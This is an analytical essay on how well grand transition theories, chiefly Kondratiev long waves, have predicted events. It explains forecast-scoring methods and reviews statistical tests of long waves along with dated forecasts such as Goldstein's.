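# The Predictive Track Record of Grand Transition Frameworks, and What It Implies for Claims About AI

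## The frameworks and what counts as a correct prediction

A grand transition framework is a general theory of how a large system, such as a society, an economy or an ecosystem, passes from one order to another, either in a recurring pattern or through a series of stages. These theories come from economics, ecology, historical sociology and futures studies. People use them to explain past revolutions, run strategy workshops, time investments and issue warnings. Some writers also apply them to artificial intelligence, and argue that it will push society past a tipping point, a threshold beyond which change reinforces itself and moves the system into a different state. The strength of that argument depends partly on how often such theories have been right before. Measuring this requires a definition of a correct prediction, and some frameworks make very few predictions that can be checked.

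### Eight frameworks

The Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev proposed in the 1920s that capitalist economies move in long waves of roughly 40 to 60 years. His followers expect two or three decades of rising prices or fast growth, then a similar period of falling prices or stagnation, then a new upswing. They disagree about whether the waves occur in prices, output or innovation.

The American writers William Strauss and Neil Howe argue in their generational theory that history repeats every 80 to 100 years in four "turnings", each about as long as a generation. The fourth is a crisis in which a society tears down its institutions and builds new ones.

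Structural-demographic theory, proposed by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, traces unrest to falling living standards, competition within the elite and a weakening state. The Political Stress Indicator combines these three pressures into a single number. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) compares revolutions to earthquakes because pressure builds slowly and can be measured, but the trigger is almost impossible to predict. The theory can therefore predict whether the danger of unrest will rise or fall over decades, but it can't give an exact date.

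The ecologist C. S. Holling's adaptive cycle has four phases: growth, conservation, release and reorganisation. A forest or an industry accumulates resources and connections, becomes rigid, breaks down and starts again. Panarchy is a set of such cycles at different scales, in which a small-scale collapse can spread upwards and a large, slow system can steady the smaller ones inside it.

The multi-level perspective describes change in technological systems such as energy and transport. Innovations grow in niches, and an established regime of firms, rules and habits resists them. Outside pressures like an oil shock sometimes open the regime to change. Proponents expect a new regime to take over when such pressure weakens the old one while a niche innovation is ready to replace it.

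Three Horizons is a workshop method. Participants draw a present system in decline, a future they want, and the unsettled period between the two, and discuss which current projects prolong the old system and which prepare the new one. The method assumes that the present system will become less suited to the world, but the participants supply nearly everything else.

Growth-curve models fit a mathematical curve to past data and extend it. In logistic substitution, a new technology takes market share from an old one along an S-shaped path. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The best-known case is *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. It found that the population would become infinite in late 2026, give or take five and a half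 years.

World3 is a computer simulation that Donella Meadows and her colleagues used for *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It links population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the run that assumed no major policy change, industrial output and then population peaked and fell during the twenty-first century.

### Useful without predicting

A framework can be useful without making correct predictions. It can give people from different professions a shared vocabulary, point them to causes they would have missed, or make a distant problem vivid.

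The multi-level perspective, for example, has three levels that Geels and Schot (2007), two of its main developers, describe as "heuristic, analytical concepts". *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026), a review of transition theories from physics to sustainability research, concludes that work in this tradition relies mostly on metaphor and qualitative case studies, and lacks formal models that could anticipate when a new regime will overtake an old one. One of its cases is offshore wind, which boomed in Britain in the early 2000s and stagnated in the Netherlands, although the two countries had started from similar positions. Researchers credit the British success to the Crown Estate, which built up powerful networks of public and private partners, while the Dutch tried to push innovation through existing rules. Policy-makers can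 learn from that comparison, but an observer in 2000 probably could not have used the three levels to predict which country would pull ahead, and the same concepts would have described a Dutch success just as well.

Krueger and colleagues observe that adding institutions, power and local context to a theory makes it represent real transitions better, but also makes it harder to test and worse at precise prediction. This trade-off seems general, so a richer framework may be more useful in a workshop but less useful for betting on outcomes.

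Even a model that gives a date can have a purpose other than prediction, as von Foerster's curve shows. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the original paper was a tongue-in-cheek warning. On this reading, von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolation fails for systems that regulate themselves, and that humanity should control its population before finite resources limited it. The original partly supports this. Its subtitle is conditional (population approaches infinity "if it grows as it has grown"), and it ends with proposals for holding the number of people constant. But it was also reasonable to read the paper as a forecast, because the three researchers wrote that they could predict the date of doomsday to within about ten years, and expressed "considerable confidence" that technology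 would keep feeding people for at least three more generations.

### Forecast, retrodiction, scenario, heuristic

A forecast is a determinate or probabilistic claim, made in advance, about what will happen. The blog post *Large predictions in history* (2013) illustrates the determinate kind with a Volvo in a five-million-pound press, which will crush the car because the force exceeds its strength by orders of magnitude. No theory of society can predict with that much certainty. Forecasts of revolutions or economic slumps are at best probabilistic, so a single outcome rarely shows whether the forecaster understood the causes.

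A retrodiction applies a theory to past events that nobody used to build it. In *Toward Cliodynamics*, Turchin (2011), the leading advocate of structural-demographic theory, defends retrodiction as the proper test for a science of history. He points out that forecasting assumes a theory is valid, whereas testing uses the match between prediction and data to judge whether it is. If two theories disagree about whether some quantity was rising or falling in a past society, and nobody yet knows which, historians can check the archives. Turchin offers this partly in answer to Karl Popper, who argued that history depends on future discoveries, which nobody can predict. Turchin replies that meteorologists cannot forecast the weather beyond about ten days either, though they understand its physics well.

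Retrodiction requires outcomes the predictor doesn't already know, which is a problem because anyone who builds a theory of revolutions already knows about 1789. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists ways around this. A scholar can publish predictions, with confidence levels, about what sealed government files contain, and wait for the files to be released. An organiser can collect newly opened documents and ask experts to guess what is in them. Both methods guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had seen it coming.

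A scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. The World3 runs are scenarios. Several rest on incompatible assumptions, so they cannot all come true, and their makers gave them no probabilities. A scenario can be wrong only if its assumptions held but the events it describes did not follow, which makes it much harder to check than a forecast.

A heuristic directs attention. It can be useful or useless, but no outcome would make it false. Three Horizons is a heuristic, and Geels and Schot describe the levels of the multi-level perspective as heuristics too.

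Problems arise when people change what they use a framework for, usually from heuristic to forecast when an audience wants to know what comes next, and back to heuristic when the forecast fails. Turchin's work shows a milder version of this tension. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021), a post on a historian's blog, finds it odd that Turchin has written that "prediction is overrated" and yet readily uses his models to make predictions for journalists. His distinction between forecasting and testing partly answers this criticism, since one can think forecasts are poor tests and still make them, but it is fair to hold him to the forecasts he publishes.

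### Five tests

The answers to five questions determine whether a claimed forecast or retrodiction is a checkable prediction and how much a success should count.

1. Did the prediction come before the outcome, or at least before the forecaster knew the outcome?
2. Did it name an observable and a period?
3. Could it have failed? Some outcome that was really possible must count as a miss.
4. Did it beat a simple rival, such as "no change" or "the trend continues"?
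5. Who scored it?

Turchin's best-known forecast shows how these criteria work. In 2010 he wrote that "growing instability" was likely in western Europe and the United States over the following ten years. He made the forecast in advance and specified a place and a period, but "instability" can't be observed without a measure, and the sentence doesn't specify one. Ten years later Turchin and Korotayev used yearly counts of anti-government demonstrations and riots. Those counts could have stayed flat, so the prediction could have failed, even if "likely" leaves some room. The forecast also differed from its simple rivals. By Turchin and Korotayev's account, violent unrest in the major Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years by 2010, so "no change" and "the trend continues" both predicted a quiet decade. This difference is the forecast's greatest strength, because a forecast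 can't outperform rivals that predict the same thing.

The forecast does worse on the fifth question. Turchin and Korotayev themselves judged it accurate, using measures they selected after most of the decade had passed. This doesn't prove bias, and they published their data, but a forecaster's verdict is weaker evidence than the same verdict from a critic. Gill and colleagues recommend "adversarial collaboration", in which scholars with competing interpretations agree beforehand on which findings would support each one.

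### What a hit is worth

The fourth test needs numbers, and the first is the base rate, which is how often an event of the given kind happens anyway. Suppose that crises of some kind start in 5% of years, independently from year to year, and that a theorist predicts a crisis within 20 years. The chance that no crisis starts is 0.95 in any one year and 0.95^20, or about 0.36, over all 20 years. A theorist with no insight would therefore be right about 64% of the time.

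The second number is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an outcome is if the theory is true than if it is false. Even if the theory makes the crisis certain, the ratio is only 1/0.64, or about 1.6. Suppose a reader gave the theory a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. After the crisis occurs, the reader should multiply those odds by the ratio to get 1.6 to 9, which raises the theory's chance of being true to only about 15%.

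Shorter windows make a hit worth more, as the same arithmetic shows for a theory that is certain of a crisis within the stated time:

| Window | Chance of a hit with no insight | Likelihood ratio of a hit | Belief after a hit, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 20 | 69% |
| 5 years | 23% | 4.4 | 33% |
| 10 years | 40% | 2.5 | 22% |
| 20 years | 64% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 40 years | 87% | 1.1 | 11% |

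Widening the meaning of "crisis" has the same effect as lengthening the window. If the word includes events that start in 10% of years, the 20-year prediction comes true by luck 88% of the time, and the ratio drops to 1.14. Most theorists are also less than certain. Under the narrower definition, a correct prediction made with 80% confidence has a ratio of only 1.25, while a miss cuts the theory's odds nearly in half.

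The 5% rate and the independence of crises are assumptions, and real crises cluster. Estimating the true base rate is often the hardest part of judging a forecast, but it is necessary, and a framework's supporters rarely do it.

### Scoring many forecasts

When a forecaster gives probabilities for many events, the Brier score summarizes the record. It is the mean of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For example, if a forecaster gives a recession an 80% chance and it happens, that forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the same forecaster gives a change of government a 30% chance and it does not happen, that forecast scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The mean is 0.065. Answering 50% both times would have scored 0.25.

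The method comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their opinion. His version counts the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately and adds them, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who could not tell one occasion from another could have done no better than 0.42, by saying 30% every time. The difference between the two scores is the forecaster's skill, which 0.19 alone would not show.

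Brier also noted that a forecaster without skill scores better by always stating the base rate than by always predicting the more common outcome with certainty. In the crisis example, if the theory has no predictive value, a theorist who predicts a crisis with certainty for every 20-year window will be right 64% of the time and score about 0.36 on the modern scale. A forecaster who gives a 64% probability every time will score 0.23. Lower scores are better, so the theorist does worse despite many correct predictions.

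Few grand frameworks supply the numbers that this requires. Forecasters who use them tend to make a single forecast about one event, in words such as "likely" or "soon". The WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, which catalogues verification methods for meteorologists, lists worded forecasts as a separate type and includes yes-or-no scoring among the ways to check them. The best one can usually do with a transition framework is also to turn its words into a yes-or-no question and find the likelihood ratio of the answer.

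### Escape routes

Forecasters can make even a prediction that names a date hard to prove wrong afterwards. Gill and colleagues warn that poorly specified claims about the past are easy to defend with justifications found later, and the same is true of claims about the future. In *The Kondratieff Cycle* (1984), the economist Murray Rothbard collected examples from the long-wave forecasters of his day. It is a polemic by a man who believed that government-driven credit expansion causes business cycles and who had argued with these forecasters for a decade. His examples are still useful because each shows a different way to defend a prediction.

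One is to move the date. Rothbard reports that most long-wave forecasters had expected a peak in 1974, 54 years after the peak of 1920, followed by falling prices. When inflation continued instead, they declared that the recession of 1973–75 had been the peak and that the real depression was still to come. Others treat this as routine. The programme of the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, held in Vienna on the day that von Foerster's paper had named, lists "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time" among its topics. There is nothing wrong with updating a model, but the revised date is a new forecast and the old one still counts as a miss.

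Forecasters can also replace the variable. When general deflation failed to appear, some pointed to falling zinc prices, or said that bank credit was "masking" the deflation. Rothbard makes a related complaint about Kondratiev, whose coal and iron production figures showed long waves only after he had divided them by population, removed the trend and taken a nine-year moving average. Each step may be defensible, but together they give an analyst many chances to find a wave.

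The third manoeuvre is to stretch the phases. Kondratiev placed his first two peaks in "the period 1810–17" and "the period 1870–75". After 1929, his followers needed to fit the boom of the 1920s into what should have been a downswing, so they inserted a "plateau" between the peak and the slump. Stretching the phases makes a correct prediction weaker evidence for the theory. If a theory places a crash somewhere in a seven-year window out of every 54 years, a crash that strikes at random falls inside the window 13% of the time, and a hit has a likelihood ratio of nearly 8. Adding a nine-year plateau widens the window to 30% of the cycle and lowers the ratio to a little over 3.

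Turchin makes the same objection to Strauss and Howe. In a post reproduced as Mike Norman Economics' *cliodynamics is not cyclical history* (2020), he describes cyclical history as "retrospective eyeballing", in which the theorist stretches the record in some places and trims it in others until it fits the cycle. His own work is more explicit, but it also leaves some room for adjustment. Besides structural pressure, Turchin and Korotayev recognise a shorter cycle of violence of about 50 years, with American peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. The cycle also implies a peak around 1820, which did not occur, and they suggest that favourable structural conditions suppressed it. They may be right, since two interacting cycles can cancel out, and their explanation makes a further claim that one could test in other countries. Until someone does, the missing peak should count as a miss.

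## Statistical tests for long waves in economic history

Soviet economists objected to Kondratiev's coal and iron figures in 1926, nearly sixty years before Rothbard made the same complaint. Much of the later argument about whether long waves exist has concerned how Kondratiev got from his raw data to his charts.

### Kondratiev's method

Kondratiev directed the Conjuncture Institute in Moscow, which studied business conditions. He assembled 25 series on prices, interest rates, wages, foreign trade and the output of coal, iron and lead, mostly for Britain, France and the United States. The longest began around 1780.

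Most of these series grew over time, so he first removed the growth. He fitted a smooth curve to each series by least squares (a straight line for English farm wages, a quadratic for pig iron, a cubic for cotton wages) and kept the residuals, the gaps between the data and the curve. He then replaced each residual with the nine-year average centred on it, to remove business cycles of seven to eleven years. He dated his third peak to 1914–20 and put the average wave at about 50 years.

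Hecht (2023), in *Are Long Waves 50 Years?*, refitted Kondratiev's curves with modern software and got coefficients close to the originals, so Kondratiev's arithmetic was sound. But his dates don't match the smoothed residuals, because he took them from the highest and lowest raw values. For English wholesale prices, he published a peak in 1814 and a trough in 1849, while the smoothed residuals peak in 1803 and reach their low in 1830.

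The choice of curve matters even more. In the 1988 survey *The Long Wave Debate 3*, Goldstein recounts how Kondratiev's colleague Dmitri Oparin extended some of the series into the 1920s, fitted new curves, and got waves of a different size and timing. Fitting a curve can also create apparent waves, because the residuals from a least-squares cubic must cross zero at least four times. Kondratiev fitted a cubic to English prices for 1780–1914, so any slow movement left in those 135 years was bound to look like about two waves or more, whether or not the economy had a cycle.

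Even with this freedom, he found long waves in only 11 of the 21 production and consumption series he examined.

### What could cause a long wave

Kondratiev believed capitalism itself produced the long wave. He adapted his teacher Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky's idea that capital accumulates for years until there is enough to build new productive capacity, and that the building then uses it up. If this is right, investment should surge early in each upswing and output should rise with it.

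The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter attributed long waves to clusters of innovation such as steam engines, railways and electricity. His account predicts that major innovations bunch at a particular point in the wave, but his successors disagree about where. Gerhard Mensch expects them in depressions, and Christopher Freeman in recoveries. Marxist writers such as Ernest Mandel focus on profits and expect decades of fast and slow industrial growth to alternate.

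Wars and changes in the money supply are a simpler explanation. Large wars divert resources to armies and push prices up, and gold discoveries increase the money supply. If these are the causes, prices and interest rates should rise and fall over decades, with no fixed period and no matching wave in physical output. American prices peaked in 1864–65, at the end of the Civil War and about eight years before prices peaked in Britain, France and Germany. War explains this timing more easily than a wave common to all the capitalist economies does.

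Leon Trotsky made a broader version of this argument in 1923, attributing the long swings to wars, revolutions, newly opened territories and new resources. Kondratiev answered that wars, inventions and gold production themselves follow a rhythm and so belong to the wave (Mustafin 2018, *Kondratiev Long Cycles*). Price data are therefore nearly useless for choosing between the two explanations, since a war at a price peak is consistent with both. Output and investment are better evidence, because only explanations internal to the economy require a wave in those series.

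### Cycles made from random numbers

Eugen Slutsky, a statistician at Kondratiev's own institute, showed in 1927 that a moving average of random numbers can look like a cycle. Economists now call this the Slutsky–Yule effect, after Slutsky and the British statistician Udny Yule, who had published related work on misleading patterns in time series.

A moving average can make random data look like waves. If independent random numbers with variance σ², one for each year, are replaced with centred nine-year averages, neighbouring averages share eight of their nine numbers. Each average has a variance of σ²/9, and the covariance of two neighbours is 8σ²/81, so their correlation is 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with zero for the raw numbers. Averages k years apart have a correlation of (9 − k)/9, which reaches zero at nine years. High values therefore tend to have high neighbours, and the plotted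 line rises and falls as though something were driving it.

These rolls are too short to be Kondratiev's wave. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, the smoothed line crosses its mean every 6.6 years on average, so a full swing takes about 13 years. Nine-year averaging makes slow movements more prominent because it removes a nine-year cycle completely but leaves a 50-year wave with 95% of its height. Movements with periods of 40 to 60 years make up less than 2% of the variance in the raw numbers and about 13% after smoothing. The averaging can therefore make a faint, accidental 50-year swing easy to see, but it can't produce a regular one.

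Fitting a trend curve probably carries the greater risk of producing false waves. Each year's prices and output depend on the previous year's, so random shocks accumulate into long drifts, and subtracting a fitted cubic turns such a drift into waves. Goldstein notes that these criticisms apply mostly to Kondratiev's output series. Kondratiev's price waves are visible in the raw figures, and even his critics generally accepted them.

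### Only about four waves

The period since 1790 is long enough for four 50-year waves and part of a fifth. Kondratiev's data covered two and a half, as his colleague Sergei Pervushin pointed out at the time. Spectral analysis breaks a series into sine waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each accounts for. The economist Casper van Ewijk, who tested for long waves in 1982, considered three waves the absolute minimum for this method.

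Spectral analysis separates nearby periods poorly when the series is short. In 138 years of data, the longest sine waves that fit a whole number of times have periods of 138, 69, 46 and 34.5 years. A peak at 52 years lies between 46 and 69, and the data can hardly distinguish it from a peak at 46 or 60.

Older records would cover more waves, but almost all are price records, and the results conflict. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev mention in *On Some Aspects of the History of Long-Wave Dynamics Research* that in the early 1920s William Beveridge found a 54-year cycle in wheat prices, though it was one of many cycles he found in the same data. A spectral study of French prices from 1500 to 1790 found no peak at that length. Hecht tested English wheat prices for 1600–1790 and found cycles of 16 to about 40 years, depending on the method.

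### Tests by variable

Schumpeter's *Business Cycles* (1939) represented the economy as the sum of three sine waves, the longest lasting 57 years, but he never measured how well they matched the data. In a 1940 review, Simon Kuznets objected that Schumpeter had no usable statistical procedure for checking his scheme. He also argued that one can separate a cycle from outside disturbances only by measuring successive cycles and averaging them. The review wasn't a test, but it identified the difficulty that later tests faced, because averaging only three or four waves removes little of the outside disturbances.

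Goldstein sorted the evidence up to the 1980s by variable. He found that the dates proposed by 33 scholars were very similar, but this is weaker evidence for long waves because many of them used the same price records and knew Kondratiev's dates. For prices between 1790 and the 1930s, most methods found a wave. Van Ewijk's spectral analysis of British, French, German and American prices for 1770–1930 showed a peak at around 50 to 60 years in all four countries, though the peaks were small relative to the margin of error. When he extended the data to 1977, the peak disappeared.

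Output divided the researchers by school. Six Marxist scholars compared growth rates between supposed upswings and downswings, and all six found the expected alternation. Scholars from other schools mostly found little or nothing, sometimes for the same country. The table gives annual growth in American industrial production, in per cent, as measured by Mandel and by a sceptic, A. van der Zwan:

| Phase | Mandel | Van der Zwan |
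|---|---|---|
| Upswing to 1873 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Downswing to 1893–94 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Upswing to 1913 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Mandel's next two figures were 2.0% for 1914–38 and 5.2% for 1939–67, so his five rates alternate as the theory requires. Five numbers in random order would alternate this way 13% of the time (16 of the 120 possible orders). Mandel also dated each series' phases from its own peaks and troughs, which makes alternation easier to find. His results for Britain and Germany are not independent confirmation, because the same world wars and the same Depression shaped all three economies. In 1984 Hans Bieshaar and Alfred Kleinknecht ran a stricter test, with phase dates fixed beforehand for 11 national series. They found long waves only after 1890, and none in Britain.

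Whether innovations appeared to cluster in depressions depended on the list of dated innovations. Mensch found such clusters. Freeman and two colleagues then dated the same innovations again, got substantially different dates, and found no support for his conclusion.

### Later tests

The best-known positive result for total output comes from Korotayev and Tsirel's *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (2010), which found a wave of 52 to 53 years in world GDP between 1870 and 2007, with a significance level between 4 and 5%. Random data of the kind they used for comparison would produce a wave at least that strong about once in 22 tries. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because a common upper bound on the likelihood ratio for a result with significance level p, 1/(−e·p·ln p), is only about 2.6 here. A reader who gave the long wave a 10% chance should raise that to 23% at most.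 The period also covers only 2.6 waves and includes two world wars and the Depression.

Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020), in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics*, later concluded that developing countries now generate the wave, whereas rich countries used to. This may be true, but one would also expect this finding if the original pattern had faded in rich countries and a different swing had appeared in developing ones.

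Several tests on single countries did not support the existence of regular long waves. Metz (2011), in *Do Kondratieff waves exist?*, found no regular long wave in British GDP after allowing for outliers (years of exceptional shock). Growth sped up and slowed down over long periods, but irregularly. Diebolt, in *Cliometrics of Economic Cycles in France*, analysed French series from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and found that no cycle, short or long, was dominant. Tausch (2013), in *The hallmarks of crisis. A new center-periphery perspective on long cycles*, is sympathetic to the theory, but in his study of 31 countries, cycles of around 60 years were clearest in Argentina, Canada and Russia. A wave in the world economy should be visible in more countries than that.

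Hecht estimated trend and cycles together and allowed the trend to change over time, which avoids the worst problem of Kondratiev's fixed curves. Across 16 of Kondratiev's series, the long cycle averaged 49.3 years. This supports the figure of 50 years if a long wave exists, but it's much weaker evidence that one exists, because the model includes a long cycle from the start and estimates its length. Hecht reports that the models fit better than a random walk with drift, but they also include short cycles, which could explain the better fit. The estimated lengths range from 39 years for English cast iron to 61 for French wholesale prices, and series that far apart would be more than 40 years out of step after two waves. The French price data cover only 68 years, so their 61-year "cycle" is a single rise and fall.

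Theodore Modis, a physicist who builds on Cesare Marchetti's energy curves, used no monetary data. In *A Hard-Science Approach to Kondratieff's Economic Cycle*, Modis (2024) divided American energy use by a fitted S-curve and compared the result with a 56-year sine wave, which explained 39% of the variation. He did the same with bank failures, homicides, hurricanes, deaths from cirrhosis and the share of women among Nobel laureates. The average correlation across all his graphs was 0.58, which means the sine wave explained about a third of the variation.

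Modis counts any alignment with the wave as support, whether a series peaks in booms (cirrhosis deaths), near the troughs (bank failures) or while the wave is falling (homicides). A sine wave is easy to match when it can start anywhere and its period can shift by two years. Modis simulated 25,000 random series and found that 2.5% of them had a correlation of at least 0.45, positive or negative, with the sunspot record. He adds that chance matches would be more common for his other series, which contain fewer cycles, and he calls the confidence levels "poor by scientific standards".

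His treatment of British wholesale prices is a real case of the Slutsky–Yule effect producing waves as long as Kondratiev's. He compared a 27-year moving average with a 55-year one. This filter keeps more than 60% of the amplitude of movements lasting 40 to 60 years, but only about 20% at 30 years and 31% at 100 years, so it would produce waves of roughly the right length even from random numbers. Even so, the sine wave explained only 8.3% of the result.

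### Waves in prices or technology only

Many proponents accept that total output shows no clear wave but say that critics should look for waves in other data. Modelski's *Kondratieff Waves, Evolution and Globalization* distinguishes research that looks for waves in GDP from research that follows basic innovations and the rise of leading industries. Brian Berry and two colleagues, whom Tausch quotes, associate the 56-year wave with prices and finance, and growth with an 18-year building cycle.

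This reply is legitimate if it makes a claim that could prove false, and the version about prices does. American prices rose by 1.7% a year in 1800–14, fell by 1.9% a year in 1815–43, rose in 1844–64, fell in 1865–96, rose in 1897–1920 and fell again until 1940. This fits the long-wave pattern well. But the peaks come at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, the Civil War and the First World War, so war explains them just as well without requiring a regular period. After 1940 prices no longer fell in downswings, and proponents now often look for waves in the inflation rate instead. A wavelet study that Hecht cites, which allows the length of the wave to vary, does find price waves of 50 to 58 years in data up to 2012. Proponents have kept the claim by replacing the price level with a more flexible pattern, which is one of the manoeuvres Rothbard described.

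Limiting the long-wave claim to prices also leaves the wave without the cause Kondratiev proposed. He explained long waves through investment, but the two studies of capital investment that Goldstein found showed no long wave. Without an investment wave, his explanation gives no reason to expect another price wave.

The technology version of the long-wave hypothesis is harder to test. Kleinknecht used an independent list of 120 innovations and proposed that new products cluster in downswings and improvements to existing processes in upswings. This claim could be refuted if the innovations were classified before anyone looked at their dates. Otherwise, almost any cluster will fit one half of the claim or the other.

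Mustafin observes that Kondratiev never named a result he would accept as a refutation, yet argues that the critics must prove a counter-thesis. The burden of proof belongs to the proponents, because they are making the claim. They can make it testable by choosing the industries, the method of removing the trend and the phase dates before the data arrive. If they choose the leading industry afterwards, they can always find one that grew fast.

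## Dated forecasts from cycles of fixed length

If a cycle has a fixed length, anyone can forecast its next turn by counting the years since the last one. Long-wave writers have done this since the 1920s, and enough of their dates have passed to score the forecasts. Dated forecasts also avoid the main problem with the statistical tests, because nobody can fit a curve to future data. But there are only a few such forecasts, and the forecasters themselves decided how to judge most of them.

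### Depressions foretold

Kondratiev is known for predicting the Great Depression. In the mid-1920s he wrote that a downswing had probably begun after the peak of 1914–20, and his downswings lasted 20 years or more, so the crash of 1929 fell in a period he expected to be bad. But he named no year, and the United States had five recessions between 1920 and 1940, so some slump was almost certain to fit. The slump of the 1930s was unusually deep, and his earlier downswings gave little reason to expect that. Rothbard examines the four supposed troughs (the 1780s, 1849, 1896 and the late 1930s) and finds a real depression only at the last. He understates the slump of the 1890s, when American unemployment was well above 10%, but he is right that output grew strongly over that downswing as a whole.

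Long-wave theory became popular again in the 1970s. Goldstein observes in *The Predictive Power of Long Wave Theory, 1989-2004* that interest in long waves is greatest in bad times, when a cycle implies that better times will follow. Long-wave forecasters therefore tend to predict a depression when many other people already fear one.

Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics at MIT, built a model of the American economy that produced a wave of about 50 years. In the model, firms that make machinery need machinery themselves, so a rise in demand feeds on itself until there is far too much capacity. Forrester concluded that the economy was near the top of such a wave and warned that the 1980s were likely to bring a depression. The recession of 1981–82 was severe, with unemployment reaching 10.8%, but an expansion of more than seven years followed.

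The economist Ravi Batra's bestseller *The Great Depression of 1990* (1987) forecast a depression from 1990 to 1996, based on a 60-year cycle and the growing concentration of wealth. A recession did start in July 1990, but it lasted eight months and output fell by less than 2%, whereas output fell by more than a quarter after 1929.

In *Stalemate in Technology*, published in German in 1975, Mensch predicted that about two-thirds of the basic innovations of the second half of the twentieth century would arrive in the decade around 1989. The World Wide Web fits this forecast well, but the microprocessor and genetic engineering, both from the early 1970s, do not. The forecast's accuracy depends on who chooses the innovations to count, and researchers disagreed even about the dates of the historical innovations Mensch used.

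### Goldstein's projections of 1988 and 1989

The political scientist Joshua Goldstein, whose survey of the long-wave evidence supplied much of the previous section, also made his own forecasts. He later checked them in print, which few people in this field have done.

Goldstein's theory rests on a feedback between growth and war. Economic growth gives the great powers the means to fight bigger wars. These wars drain the world economy and push up prices, and growth stays weak until the economy has rebuilt. *A War-Economy Theory of the Long Wave*, which Goldstein presented in 1989, tested this on data for 1750–1935 by regressing each variable on its own past values and those of the others. Growth and war affected each other over lags of up to 12 years, roughly as he expected, and war raised prices. He found no significant link with innovation, which was also part of his theory.

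He left out the years after 1935 because the Second World War did not fit. In his theory a great war ends an upswing, but this one came at the beginning of one. He blamed the sudden entry of American resources into the European war system, and admitted that the twentieth century might have permanently broken the cycle. He then used the theory to look ahead, with the largest war in the record excluded.

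Production turns 10 to 15 years before war and prices do, so the wave has four phases:

- In **expansion**, production, investment, war and prices all rise.
- In **stagflation**, war is severe and prices rise fast, while production stalls.
- In **stagnation**, growth is low, war declines and inflation is low.
- In **rebirth**, growth picks up while prices and war stay low.

Goldstein dated the last price peak to 1980, which in his scheme put the world in stagnation in 1989, with rebirth due to start around 1995. In *The Past and the Future*, the last chapter of his 1988 book *Long Cycles*, he wrote that he was "emphatically not making a prediction" and offered a baseline projection of what would happen if past dynamics continued. His projections can still be checked because they describe observable things in a stated period, and he treated them as testable in 2004.

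Goldstein reported in that review that they had shown "strong predictive power". He used American data on military spending as a share of GDP, consumer prices, and growth in GDP per person.

Military spending fell, as he had projected. The forecast deserves some credit, because he developed it during Ronald Reagan's military build-up, which he called "counter-cyclical". But spending was already falling by the time the book and the paper appeared, from about 6% of GDP in 1986 to about 5.5% in 1989. Extending that trend would have predicted roughly 3.7% in 2000, which accounts for most of the fall to the actual figure of about 3%. The collapse of the Soviet Union, which he had not forecast, also explains much of the fall.

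Inflation stayed low, again as projected. It had risen from 1.8% in 1986 to 4.5% in 1989, so extending the latest trend would have given a wrong forecast, but assuming that inflation would stay near its average for the previous few years would have been about right.

For production, by contrast, Goldstein had expected growth to speed up, but he found that US growth rates had become steadier, at around 3% per person for nine years after two decades of sharp swings. He wrote that he was not sure what to make of this. National accounts suggest that US growth per person averaged about 2% a year in 1970–91 and 2.2% in 1992–2004, a difference too small to mark a change of phase. His theory also concerns the leading economies as a group, and he conceded that it was debatable whether the United States represents them. Japan's economy, then the second largest, grew by more than 4% a year in the 1980s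 and by about 1% a year between 1992 and 1999.

According to the paper's abstract, investment, innovation and real wages also fitted the scheme, but the review contains no figures for any of them. The paper also quotes the 1989 definition of stagnation as including falling real wages, although in the original they recover in that phase. This looks like a slip, but it shows why someone other than the forecaster should score the forecasts.

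The timing was also imprecise. The 1989 paper put the start of rebirth at "?1995", and the review moved it to 1992, a date that matched both the end of the 1990–91 recession and the spacing in his diagram of an ideal wave. The 1988 chapter had called an upturn in the late 1980s about as plausible as one in the late 1990s. An American recovery began in every decade from the 1940s to the 2000s, so the forecast depended almost entirely on the new growth being faster and lasting, but it was not much faster.

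### What he projected next

The 2004 review also projected the rest of the wave, though Goldstein said he had no particular reason to think it would keep to schedule. Inflation would begin to trend upward around 2005, strong growth would continue until production peaked around 2015, war would peak in the late 2020s, and prices would peak around 2030.

Inflation did not rise on schedule. American consumer prices rose by about 2.6% a year from 1991 to 2004, but by only 2.0% a year from 2004 to 2020. In the 2010s inflation was lower than in any decade since the 1930s. It then jumped to 8% in 2022 and was back to about 3% by 2024. The jump lasted about three years, too short for a late long-wave upswing in prices, which should last two decades. From 2004 to 2025 inflation averaged about 2.6% a year, the same as from 1991 to 2004, so a forecast of "no change" would have been almost exactly right.

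Economic growth also didn't match the forecast. GDP per person grew by about 1% a year between 2004 and 2015, half the rate of the supposed rebirth phase, because of the 2008 financial crisis and the slow recovery. It then grew by nearly 2% a year between 2015 and 2024, when the scheme required a slowdown.

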